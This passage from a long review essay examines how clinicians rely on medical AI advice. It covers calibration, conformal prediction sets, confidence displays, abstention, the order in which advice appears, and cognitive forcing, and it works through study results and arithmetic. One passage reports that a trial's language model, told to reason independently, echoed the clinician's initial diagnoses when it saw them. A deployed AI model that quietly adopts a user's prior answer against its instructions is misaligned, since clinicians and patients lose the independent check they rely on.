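The tool is overconfident by 30 points on portable X-rays and underconfident by 7.5 points on the others, and these gaps cancel when all the X-rays are averaged together. If the hospital groups the X-rays by type instead, the average calibration error is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.12, or 12 points. The vendor could truthfully call this tool calibrated, yet eight of its ten errors would be on portable X-rays, which tend to come from the sickest patients.

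Developers often correct confidence figures with temperature scaling. A classifier gives each diagnosis a score and then converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number, *T*:

probability of diagnosis *k* = exp(*zₖ* / *T*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

Here *zₖ* is the score for diagnosis *k*, and the sum covers all the diagnoses. Developers choose the *T* that best fits the known diagnoses of patients they kept out of training. The network in the earlier example scored pneumonia at 4 and heart failure at 0, which gives pneumonia a probability of 98%. With a *T* of 2, the scores become 2 and 0, and the probability falls to 88%. Pneumonia still comes first because dividing every score by the same *T* changes the model's confidence without changing the order of the diagnoses.

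Using a single temperature *T* for all X-rays doesn't correct the confidence scores for portable ones. Confidence already matches accuracy overall, so the best value of *T* is 1, which leaves every score unchanged. If the diagnosis is a yes-or-no question and the hospital fits *T* separately for each type of X-ray, *T* is about 5.4 for portable X-rays, which lowers a score of 90% to 60%, and about 0.6 for the rest, which raises a score of 90% to 97.5%.

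That fix relies on very little evidence, though. Twelve correct out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 39% to 78%. If a hospital defines similar cases more narrowly, for example as portable X-rays of women over 80, the figure is more relevant but based on even fewer cases.

### Sets of possible diagnoses

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers that will contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* applies it to a skin-lesion classifier. The procedure has four steps:

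1. Set aside some patients with known diagnoses whom the model has never seen (about 500 in the skin-lesion work).
2. For each patient, score how far the model was from the truth, for example as one minus the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores and find the one that 90% of them don't exceed. With a small correction for sample size, this is the 451st of 500.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than that threshold.

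Suppose the 451st score is 0.85. The set then includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If a patient's probabilities are 92% for pneumonia, 5% for heart failure and 3% for COPD, the set contains only pneumonia. If they are 48%, 40% and 12%, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

This works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. However, *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* points out that it assumes new patients are exchangeable with those set aside, which roughly means that they come from the same mix. The guarantee also holds only on average, so sets that contained the right answer for 78 of the 80 ordinary X-rays but only 12 of the 20 portable ones would still meet the 90% target.

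A prediction set with several answers is easy to misread. For example, a model that predicts whether a lung cancer will respond to treatment may return both "response" and "no response". *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* explains that this result means the measurements are inconclusive, not that the treatment will fail. The patient therefore needs closer monitoring or more tests rather than a change of treatment.

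Prediction sets may also include unlikely diagnoses. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the sets for images of cervical cells with the classes that several experts had assigned. The sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones. The guarantee covers only whether the set includes the true class, so a set that lists every class would satisfy it. A clinician may also assume that any diagnosis outside the set is impossible. Spitzer and colleagues found that GPT-4's ranked lists of five diagnoses made wrong answers harder for radiologists to reject, and suspected that the radiologists had made a similar assumption.

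### Fetal-heart specialists and a confidence figure

*Interaction between clinicians and artificial intelligence to detect fetal atrioventricular septal defects* (Day, Matthew and colleagues, 2024) tested confidence figures and heatmaps on ten clinicians at a fetal cardiology centre: two consultant cardiologists, three trainees and five sonographers. They looked for a defect in the wall and valves between the heart's chambers. Each clinician saw the same 500 ultrasound images in four versions, all in random order: with no AI, with the AI's yes-or-no answer, with its confidence after temperature scaling, and with a Grad-CAM heatmap.

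The AI alone was right on 79.8% of images and the clinicians alone on 84.4%. With the AI's yes-or-no answer, the clinicians reached 86.5%, so they gained from a tool less accurate than they were. The published figures imply that their accuracy rose from about 86.5% to about 91% on the images the AI got right, but every kind of AI output lowered it on the images the AI got wrong.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
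|---|---|
| Image alone | 76.1% |
| AI's answer | 69.3% |
| AI's confidence | 64.9% |
| Heatmap | 64.4% |

Neither the confidence figure nor the heatmap improved overall accuracy over the answer alone. The sample was small, with ten people from one centre, but they made 20,000 judgements between them and each saw every version of every image, so the comparison is better controlled than most in this field.

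A confidence figure could make errors more persuasive because of how it is calculated. In a yes-or-no task, a model gives whichever answer it scores as more likely, so its confidence in that answer never drops below 50%, and even the lowest figure looks like mild support.

Clinicians can also misread a perfectly calibrated confidence figure. When a tool reports 70% confidence, it is right on 70% of all the images given that figure, including the many on which the clinician agrees with it. If the clinician is right on 84% of these images and makes errors unrelated to the tool's, then out of every 100, only the tool will be right on about 11 and only the clinician on about 25. When the two disagree, the tool is therefore right about 31% of the time.

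| Tool's stated confidence | Chance that the tool is right when this clinician disagrees |
|---|---|
| 70% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% |
| 90% | 63% |
| 95% | 78% |

A clinician who is right 84% of the time should overrule the tool whenever its confidence is below 84%, while a colleague who is right only 60% of the time should accept anything above 60%. If the tool is 70% confident, the first should overrule it and the second should accept its advice. Few clinicians know their own accuracy well enough to apply this rule. The exact numbers will also differ in practice, because some images are hard for everyone and so the clinician's errors overlap with the tool's.

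The mix of patients also matters. Half of the images in the experiment showed the defect. At the AI's published error rates, about 76% of its positive results would be correct in that sample. If only one fetus in 1,000 had the defect, about 0.3% of positive results would be correct. If a developer calibrated the AI's confidence on the experiment's mix of images, clinicians whose patients rarely had the defect would see confidence figures that were far too high.

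### Confidence labels on puzzles

Experiments with the public show that people respond strongly to stated confidence. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people attempted 20 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them. Each piece of advice carried a label of high, medium or low confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label suited the advice (high for a right answer or low for a wrong one) and by only two points when it didn't. They tended to accept wrong answers labelled as high confidence and to reject right answers labelled as low.

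Fregosi and colleagues conclude that well-calibrated confidence improves decisions. However, they classed each answer as calibrated or miscalibrated on its own, but calibration is a property of a set of answers. A well-calibrated tool will still be wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives 90% confidence, and their method would class each of those errors as miscalibrated. No developer could supply only confidence labels that match whether each answer turns out to be right. Everyone in the experiment saw labels, so the results don't show whether people would have done better or worse without them.

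*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), another puzzle experiment, did include that comparison. People who saw the AI's probability recovered from 37.5% of its wrong predictions, compared with 16.2% for people who saw explanations from a language model. They also agreed with its correct predictions less often (75.8% against 84.2%), and their accuracy was not significantly better than that of people who saw only the prediction. The probability seems to have made people more cautious about both good and bad advice.

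### Accuracy on similar cases

A hospital could instead show clinicians how often the tool has been right for similar patients. Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) recommend this for clinical software in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, based on a study with 272 participants. They report that showing a system's performance on similar past cases improved decisions, whereas stating its overall accuracy did not. They also report that performance on similar cases was especially valuable to show when the AI was wrong but confident.

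None of this evidence comes from clinical decisions. The study appears to be the one that *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) had already reported, which has the same number of participants and mostly the same authors. US adults from an online panel guessed whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice rounds, each participant made 40 guesses and learned after every one whether it was right. The AI was right on 32 of the 40.

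To produce the figure for similar cases, the researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict the AI's errors. The tree sorted people into groups with similar characteristics, and the screen showed the share of each group that the AI had classified correctly, such as 82.5%. The tree was only 66% accurate at predicting the AI's errors.

| What participants saw | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
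| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Answer and confidence | 82.5% |
| Answer and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the groups in the last two rows did significantly better than people without AI, by 1.8 and 1.4 correct guesses out of 40. People shown the confidence figure did at least as well as those shown the record on similar people.

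People who knew the AI was 80% accurate followed it more often, but the increase was almost the same whether its answer was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, knowing the figure changed their bias toward accepting the advice but not their sensitivity to whether it was correct.

The claim about confident errors is less well supported. The researchers chose the AI's eight errors so that the confidence figure and the record on similar people were both suitably low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. Compared with showing the answer alone, adding the confidence figure multiplied the odds of following a misleadingly confident error by 2.8, and adding the record multiplied them by 1.9. A participant who would otherwise follow these errors 75% of the time would follow them about 89% of the time with the confidence figure and about 85% of the time with the record.

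| Signal | Wrong answers followed when the signal was low | Wrong answers followed when the signal was high |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| Confidence | 65% | 89% |
| Accuracy on similar people | 62% | 85% |

When the AI was wrong and confident, both the confidence figure and the AI's record on similar people made people more likely to follow it. The record did slightly less harm, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across all eight errors, the good and bad effects of these signals roughly cancelled out, so the better scores came mainly from people accepting more of the AI's correct answers.

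The researchers also selected cases in which the two signals agreed. In practice, the best reason to show a record on similar patients is that it may contradict the confidence figure, as it would for the portable X-rays, where the tool reports 90% confidence but has been right 60% of the time. If clinicians working alone are right on 15 of the 20 portable X-rays, using their readings instead of the tool's would raise the hospital's total from 90 correct to 93.

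Some displays present a model's confidence as if it were past performance. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), participants read that the model was correct a certain number of times out of ten on individuals similar to the one shown, but the number was the model's confidence, rounded. Frequencies may be easier to understand than probabilities, but on a portable X-ray, where the tool's confidence is inflated, this wording would misstate its record.

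### A benchmark score and a traffic light

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested accuracy cues with 72 physicians in a trial that planted errors in three of six cases. The cues were the model's benchmark score and a traffic-light rating of each case, drawn from three other models. Physicians' scores rose by 7.6 points with the cues. This is about half of the 14 points that trained physicians lost to planted errors in the team's earlier trial, though the two trials used different models.

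Physicians received both cues together, so the result can't be attributed to either one alone. The rating probably accounted for most of the effect. The benchmark score is the same for all six cases, so physicians couldn't use it to tell which three contain errors, and a similar figure barely helped in the income experiment. The score may still have contributed by making physicians take the ratings more seriously. A trial with four groups (neither cue, each cue alone, and both) would show how much each cue contributes.

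A planted error is also an easy test for this kind of rating, because the researchers put the mistake into one model's advice and the other three models are unlikely to repeat it. Natural errors may be harder to detect, since models that learned from similar text may go wrong on the same patients. Suppose a tool misdiagnoses ten of 100 patients, and the other models disagree with it in four of those cases but make the same mistake in six. A physician would see a warning for the four and a green light for the six. If physicians respond to a misleading green light as the public responded to misleading confidence, they will follow those six errors more readily than if they had seen no rating.

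A hospital could measure this during local validation by counting how many of the tool's errors get a green light.

### Telling people about a tool's limits

Developers can also warn users about a tool's weaknesses before they use it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 UK adults rated a skin-cancer tool's predictions for 15 images. Each screen showed a melanoma score, a heatmap and a reliability score, which reflected how closely the image resembled the model's training images. During the introduction, some participants saw no examples, and others saw examples of strong predictions, weak ones or both. One group also saw that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a skin lesion could greatly change the prediction.

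Compared with seeing no examples, only that last demonstration brought people's trust in individual predictions closer to the tool's actual performance. The difference was significant in only three of six analyses, and overall trust in the system did not change. Which 15 cases a person happened to see mattered more than the introduction.

People's trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. They had little chance to learn, because only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses. Participants in the income experiment got feedback after every guess. The skin-cancer study recorded ratings but no decisions, so we don't know whether the demonstration would have made anyone reject a wrong prediction.

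In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) asked 196 members of the public to judge models that read handwritten digits. Some participants saw pictures of the models' uncertainty, which combined a global explanation (a map of the whole dataset, with uncertain regions in a lighter colour) with local ones (individual digits the model had marked as certain or uncertain). These participants placed more trust in the more certain of two models. But they found the pictures no more satisfying or trustworthy than other participants found plain accuracy percentages.

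The preference for the more certain model is weak evidence that participants calibrated their trust well, although the researchers count it as successful calibration. The two models had the same stated accuracy but differed both in how much uncertainty they reported and in whether the digits they marked as uncertain looked hard to read. When asked what had decided their view, 36 participants named the amount of uncertainty and 29 named the individual digits. Anyone who judges by the amount alone will prefer an overconfident model to an equally accurate one that flags its doubtful cases.

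An uncertainty signal may be more useful if it also points to its source. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, train a network to compress a patient's record into a few numbers and then rebuild it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the patient is unlike those in the training data. The method weights the mismatch for each feature by that feature's importance to the prediction and adds up the results:

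uncertainty = Σ *wⱼ* × |*xⱼ* − *x̂ⱼ*|

Here *xⱼ* is the patient's value for feature *j*, *x̂ⱼ* is the rebuilt value and *wⱼ* is the weight. In one case, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man who smoked and drank but was otherwise healthy. The uncertainty was 0.916, and the entry "smoker: yes" contributed 0.48 of it. This breakdown, unlike the total alone, prompted an oncologist to say that a yes or no was not enough and that they needed to know how much the man smoked.

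Wang and colleagues tested the idea with five medical experts, who looked at images of blood cells. Compared with uncertainty scores alone, the explanations increased the experts' confidence in correct predictions and reduced it in incorrect ones. This is the right pattern, but the sample was very small. In the team's own data on colorectal cancer, a standard measure of uncertainty also tracked the model's errors more closely than the underlying score did (a correlation of 0.70 against 0.60).

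### When the tool declines to advise

A radiologist in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complains that "the software will never say that it doesn't know." Developers can change that by letting the tool abstain, an approach also called selective prediction. In the simplest version, the tool answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise leaves the case to the clinician. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) illustrates this with medical image models that rate their own confidence from 1 to 10 and show advice only when the rating is above a cut-off. Clinicians then have fewer suggestions to check, and a larger share of them are right.

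Forecasts of the benefit of selective prediction usually assume that clinicians who get no advice will decide as they would without the tool. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested that assumption with 259 US clinicians. As in the Michigan trial of biased models, participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was causing a patient's breathing failure. They also chose treatments. Each diagnosed three patients without AI and then six with it. Half the clinicians saw all the model's predictions, including its bad ones. For the others, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the bad predictions, but predictions for the patient's other conditions stayed on the screen.

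| Cases where the model did badly | No AI | Prediction shown | Model abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Absent conditions diagnosed as present | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Present conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Abstention undid most of the harm to diagnostic accuracy, but the clinicians made different mistakes. They missed more conditions than they did without AI, though this increase was not statistically significant. They also left about a third more conditions untreated, which was a significant increase. For a patient with pneumonia, a missed course of antibiotics may be much worse than an unnecessary one.

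Some clinicians may have taken the model's deferral as a sign that the condition was absent. Everyone in the abstention group had first confirmed, in a required question, that a deferral did not mean this, but people can know a rule and still fail to follow it. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily than the hidden one. If so, a tool that hides all its predictions for a difficult patient might cause fewer omissions than one that hides only some.

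Nurse practitioners and physician assistants seemed to depend on the model more than doctors did. Bad predictions cut their diagnostic accuracy from 72% to 51%, but it recovered to 66% when the model abstained. Among doctors, bad predictions cut accuracy from 65% to 59%. The study was too small to test whether the two groups really differed.

The cases on which a model abstains also tend to be the ones clinicians diagnose least accurately. Without AI, participants were right on 80% of the diagnoses that the model mostly got right and on 66% of those it mostly got wrong. A hospital that introduces abstention should therefore expect the deferred cases to need more time, another test or a second opinion.

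The trial also gave abstention an advantage that no real tool has. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses and chose by hand which predictions to hide. The model was right on only 10% of the hidden predictions, compared with 91% of the visible ones. A tool in clinical use has to rely on its own estimate of uncertainty, which misses errors made with high confidence. The tool in the X-ray example would not have abstained on any portable X-ray, because it reported 90% confidence for all of them.

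## When the advice appears and how clinicians are made to check it

Besides hiding advice on difficult cases, developers can change when advice appears for every case. They can show it from the start, after the clinician has recorded a judgement, or only when the clinician asks for it.

### One patient and three sequences

Suppose a 74-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath. Working alone, the doctor would diagnose heart failure. The tool suggests pneumonia.

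- **Advice at once.** "Pneumonia" is on the screen when the doctor opens the X-ray. The doctor looks for signs of infection, finds a faint shadow and diagnoses pneumonia. The record shows that the doctor and the tool agreed.
- **Advice after a first judgement.** The doctor enters heart failure, and the software then shows pneumonia. The doctor can keep the diagnosis, change it or order a blood test to help decide. The record shows the disagreement and how the doctor resolved it.
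- **Advice on request.** The doctor feels sure of heart failure and never opens the advice. The record shows only the doctor's diagnosis.

Showing the advice at once caused an error if the patient has heart failure, but prevented one if she has pneumonia. In the second case, the doctor who never opened the advice missed the diagnosis.

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first. A doctor who sees the tool's advice from the start may anchor on it. Requiring doctors to make their own diagnosis first does not rule out anchoring, because they may anchor on that diagnosis instead.

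Recording doctors' first judgements gives the hospital better data, because agreement with the tool alone doesn't show whether the advice made a difference. The hospital can count how often doctors switched to the tool's answer and check how many switches were improvements.

### Who goes first in image reading

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the timing of AI advice with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's results with the image. The other eight recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's results and could then revise them.

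| | Advice at once | Advice after a first judgement |
|---|---|---|
| AI-flagged findings marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| The same, for findings needing urgent care | 67% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |

*\*For findings that radiologists seldom dispute.*

The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, so comparing findings just below and just above that cut-off tests for anchoring. Radiologists who saw the advice from the start marked 20% of findings just below the cut-off as present and 48% of those just above it, a gap of 28 points. Among radiologists who made their own judgment before seeing the advice, the gap was 15 points. They rarely changed their judgments afterwards, so most of that gap must reflect real differences between the findings. Seeing the flag early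 therefore accounts for roughly 13 of the 28 points.

Radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's advice changed their minds on only about 5% of the findings where they and the AI disagreed, which was probably too few. The AI was right on 94% of all findings, and the published figures imply that it was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements that remained. However, the researchers defined the right answer as the majority view of other radiologists, who often disagreed with each other.

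Radiologists took about 190 seconds per image whether or not they recorded a first judgement. But those who recorded one found the advice useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% for those who did not. They had already finished reading the image, so the advice could only confirm their reading or prompt them to recheck it. With 19 participants, most of these differences, including the one in usefulness, could be due to chance.

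### When the AI sees the doctor's answer

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared having the AI go first with having the clinician go first, among 70 clinicians who used a language model to diagnose cases. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. The three-point gap between the orders is small for a trial of this size. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, notes that the trial did not show clinicians with AI to be better than the AI alone.

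The order also changed the AI's answers. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a sample of 58 cases from the trial. The AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it went second, compared with 3% when it went first. The researchers had told the AI to reason independently, but it evidently used what the clinician wrote.

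If the AI has seen the doctor's first judgement, its agreement may only repeat the prompt, as in the earlier tests that put hints in exam questions. This defeats much of the purpose of a first judgement. The title of *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) indicates that the influence can help or harm. A simple precaution is to have the software finish its own analysis before it receives the doctor's.

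*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also compares the two orders. But junior specialists judged first while residents used the AI throughout, so experience could explain any difference between the groups.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means designing software so that users have to think before they accept its advice. The software might delay the advice, require users to give their own answer first, or ask them why the advice could be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements.

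Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They asked 199 members of the US public to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in three-quarters of the meals. In some versions of the task, people saw the AI's suggestion and reasons at once. In the three forcing versions, they had to click a button to see them in one, give their own answer first in another, and wait 30 seconds in the third.

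| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people subjected to it still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy rose by only one point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a 19-point gain on those meals would by itself have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points. This implies that forcing lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right. At those rates, forcing would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 80% of the time.

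Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The evidence for this, the experiment's best-known finding, is weaker than that wording suggests. On five-point scales, preference averaged 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without, and trust averaged 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, although people did find the forcing designs significantly more complex.

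The claim depends largely on a correlational finding that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. That may partly reflect differences between people, because someone keen on AI will tend both to rate the system highly and to follow its advice.

The researchers also checked whether forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers, which had to include the best replacement, from 2% to 11% among those people and from 3% to 6% among the others. But both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the right ingredient, so whether forcing helped one group more depends on the measure.

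### Accepting part of a recommendation

Clinicians can follow part of a treatment plan, whereas they often have to accept or reject a diagnosis as a whole. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while making treatment decisions for four sepsis patients from real, anonymised records. The clinicians saw an AI recommendation on intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for three of the patients.

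Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation whole, and two accepted at least part of every one. The largest group, 12 clinicians, did what the researchers call negotiating. One, for example, would have started the fluids and added the vasopressor a couple of hours later if the patient had not responded. This clinician accepted both treatments but changed the timing, which a simple count of agreement would not show.

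The recommendation was on the screen from the start, but seven clinicians kept to their own assessment. One said the AI "made me question more than I would've" but did not change their mind. Experienced clinicians may form a judgement before they read the advice, regardless of what the software shows first.

Clinicians rated the AI's advice as more useful and reassuring when they could see which measurements had influenced it, but they didn't follow it more often. They chose the full recommended treatment about 42% of the time with or without an explanation, and 33% of the time when they had not seen the recommendation. Low agreement is unsurprising because the researchers had picked patients for whom the AI departed from usual practice. Nobody knows which treatments were best, so the study can't show whether negotiating over the AI's advice improved care.

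### A copilot that clinicians could question

The tool in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* predicted death within a year for dialysis patients and preterm birth for women carrying more than one baby, and it gave clinicians several ways to inspect its predictions. They could follow a patient's risk from visit to visit, see the test results behind each point, and open the history of any factor in a ranked list. They could also compare the patient with others and read a summary written by a language model.

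Each of the 16 clinicians assessed five patients with the tool and five with a plain summary of the record. The researchers could analyse time and accuracy for only some of them.

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 100) | 47.5 | 41.6 | 16 |
| Time per patient | 113 seconds | 118 seconds | 12 |
| Correct assessments | 25 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 8 |

Only the fall in workload was statistically significant. The five senior clinicians improved from 14 correct assessments out of 25 to 20, while the three junior clinicians fell from 11 out of 15 to 9, but neither change was significant.

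Seniors also checked more. In screen recordings, they inspected points on the risk curve 2.1 times on average, compared with 0.6 for juniors, and more often compared past trends with current values. One chief physician noticed that the language model had cited a digestive disease that was not in the patient's record. Another doctor found that the model's emphasis on sodium and parathyroid hormone "opened up my thinking" beyond the markers she usually watched.

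The three juniors in the recordings took 75 seconds per patient with the tool and 111 without it. They may have been accepting its output unchecked, but three people are too few to establish that. If the pattern is real, the clinicians who most need to check the output are the least likely to do so when checking is optional. The researchers conclude that designers should enforce "cognitive friction" to make users verify the output, but they did not test a version of the tool that does this.

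### The case against passive explanations

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) list the belief that explanations can calibrate trust among the false assumptions of explainable AI. In their view, people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent and don't evaluate its content, so explanations raise trust in correct and incorrect advice alike. They argue that software must make users verify the advice, for example by asking "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?"

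They also argue on logical grounds against explaining one model with a simpler one. If the simpler model matches the original completely, the original was already understandable. If it doesn't, the mismatch needs explaining too, and so on without end. This argument sets the standard too high, because an incomplete explanation can still be useful if someone has measured how closely it matches the model.

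The argument about trust is stronger, and it fits several experiments in which explanations made people more likely to follow advice but no better at judging whether it was right. But Afroogh and colleagues rely on an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that doesn't show that enforced checking calibrates trust either. People using the three designs meant to enforce checking still followed 48% of the wrong suggestions. They also saw the same explanations as everyone else, so the result suggests that explanations work better when people make an effort. None of the designs required people to consider why the advice might be wrong.

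Afroogh and colleagues prefer expert testing and certification of AI systems to explanations of how they work, and compare this to patients taking medicines without knowing how they work. The comparison is a good argument for testing a tool before anyone uses it, but a weaker one for making clinicians check every output, because patients don't test each dose before taking it.

Some passive displays have also helped. Annotations on head scans reduced under-reliance, radiologists did better with step-by-step reasoning than without AI, and physicians made better diagnoses when advice with planted errors came with traffic-light ratings. Gor and colleagues cite work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations improved reliance when they showed where and why the AI might fail. Clinicians may not need to be forced to check advice if it comes with a mark they can check in seconds or a warning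 that appears on the right cases.

### What enforced checks cost

A 30-second delay on each of 100 images would add 50 minutes to a radiologist's day, unless the radiologist used the time to read the image. Consulting AI can slow clinicians down even without enforced checks. *AI Consilium* describes a trial in which physicians managed patients better with GPT-4 but took longer.

People also get used to checks. *Who Does What?*, a 2026 paper on the roles people give to language models, notes that some studies found forcing worsened automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a literature-review tool with mandatory checkpoints. Afterwards, 22 of 63 users said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. Giving people more to check may not help either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a study in which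 seeing each step of a language model's work made users more critical but overloaded them, and did not improve their performance.

The biggest problem may be that clinicians reject good advice. The *Third annual transplant AI symposium* report describes a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. The AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, yet on average they did no better with its help, because they gave its output too little weight. A prompt asking them why the AI might be wrong would probably have led them to give it even less.

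Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure. This would save time but, like abstention, would not catch the errors the AI makes with high confidence.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest the opposite check, in which a radiologist who disagrees with a confident AI about a critical finding would have to write down why. A hospital that records clinicians' first judgements could use those records to choose between the two prompts. It could ask clinicians to justify rejecting advice if they reject too much good advice, or to justify changing their minds if they accept too much bad advice.

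The system can also prompt clinicians to consider what further information would settle the disagreement. One intensive-care clinician in Sivaraman and colleagues' study said that if the AI disagreed about fluids, they would go to the bedside, raise the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded, and do an ultrasound scan. These checks take longer than answering a question on a screen, but they provide new evidence that can correct either the clinician or the AI.

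## How trust changes after a tool is in use

Clinicians can sometimes settle a disagreement with an AI tool at the bedside within minutes. More often, they accept or reject its advice and find out much later, or never, whether they were right. Learning how cases turned out is their best way to match their trust to the tool's reliability, so it matters which outcomes they hear about.

### What good feedback could do

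Suppose a doctor expects a new tool to be right for 80% of patients, and holds that belief about as firmly as if they had already seen it get eight patients right and two wrong. The doctor then learns the true diagnoses of ten more patients. The tool was right for five and wrong for five. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a belief in the light of evidence, and here it amounts to adding the new counts to the old ones:

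estimated reliability = (8 + 5) / (10 + 10) = 65%

A doctor who starts with better evidence should change their estimate less. If the 80% came from a validation study of 1,000 similar patients, the same ten cases would lower the estimate only to 79.7%.

Feedback can also make trust more specific. Suppose the five errors were all on portable X-rays and the five correct answers were all on ordinary ones. A doctor who keeps one tally would estimate the tool's accuracy at 65% for both types. A doctor who keeps a separate tally for each type, both starting from eight right and two wrong, would estimate 87% for ordinary X-rays and 53% for portable ones.

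Clinicians who ask for a trial period want evidence of this kind, but ordinary practice is a poor source of it.

### Why ordinary practice teaches so little

A doctor may hear about only some outcomes. Suppose the doctor learns of all five correct answers but only one of the five errors, because the other four patients went to a different hospital when they got worse. The estimate becomes 13/16, or 81%, when it should have fallen to 65%. Other outcomes arrive too late. A cancer the tool missed may take a year to cause symptoms, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model.

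Treatment can also change the outcome that a tool predicted. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. If a tool predicts that a patient will die and the team stops treatment partly for that reason, the patient's death can make a wrong prediction look correct. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes these effects as feedback loops, in which acting on a model's output changes the performance that a hospital later measures.

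When a tool's errors are rare, its error rate is hard to judge from experience, even if every outcome is known. A tool that is wrong for 2% of patients has a 36% chance of being right for 50 in a row, and one that is wrong for 4% has a 13% chance. A doctor who sees 50 correct results in a row therefore can't tell whether the error rate is the 2% the vendor stated or twice that. By the time there are enough cases to tell, the hospital's patients or the model may have changed.

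### Doctors given a wrong label and the evidence against it

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) removed most of these obstacles. They gave physicians immediate feedback on every patient and tested whether the physicians would notice that an AI's classification was wrong.

The researchers recruited doctors through an online survey platform and analysed the answers of 223 (105 in the first experiment and 118 in the second). Each doctor saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

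The labels made no difference to recovery rates in either experiment. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the correct rating to be the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

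| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
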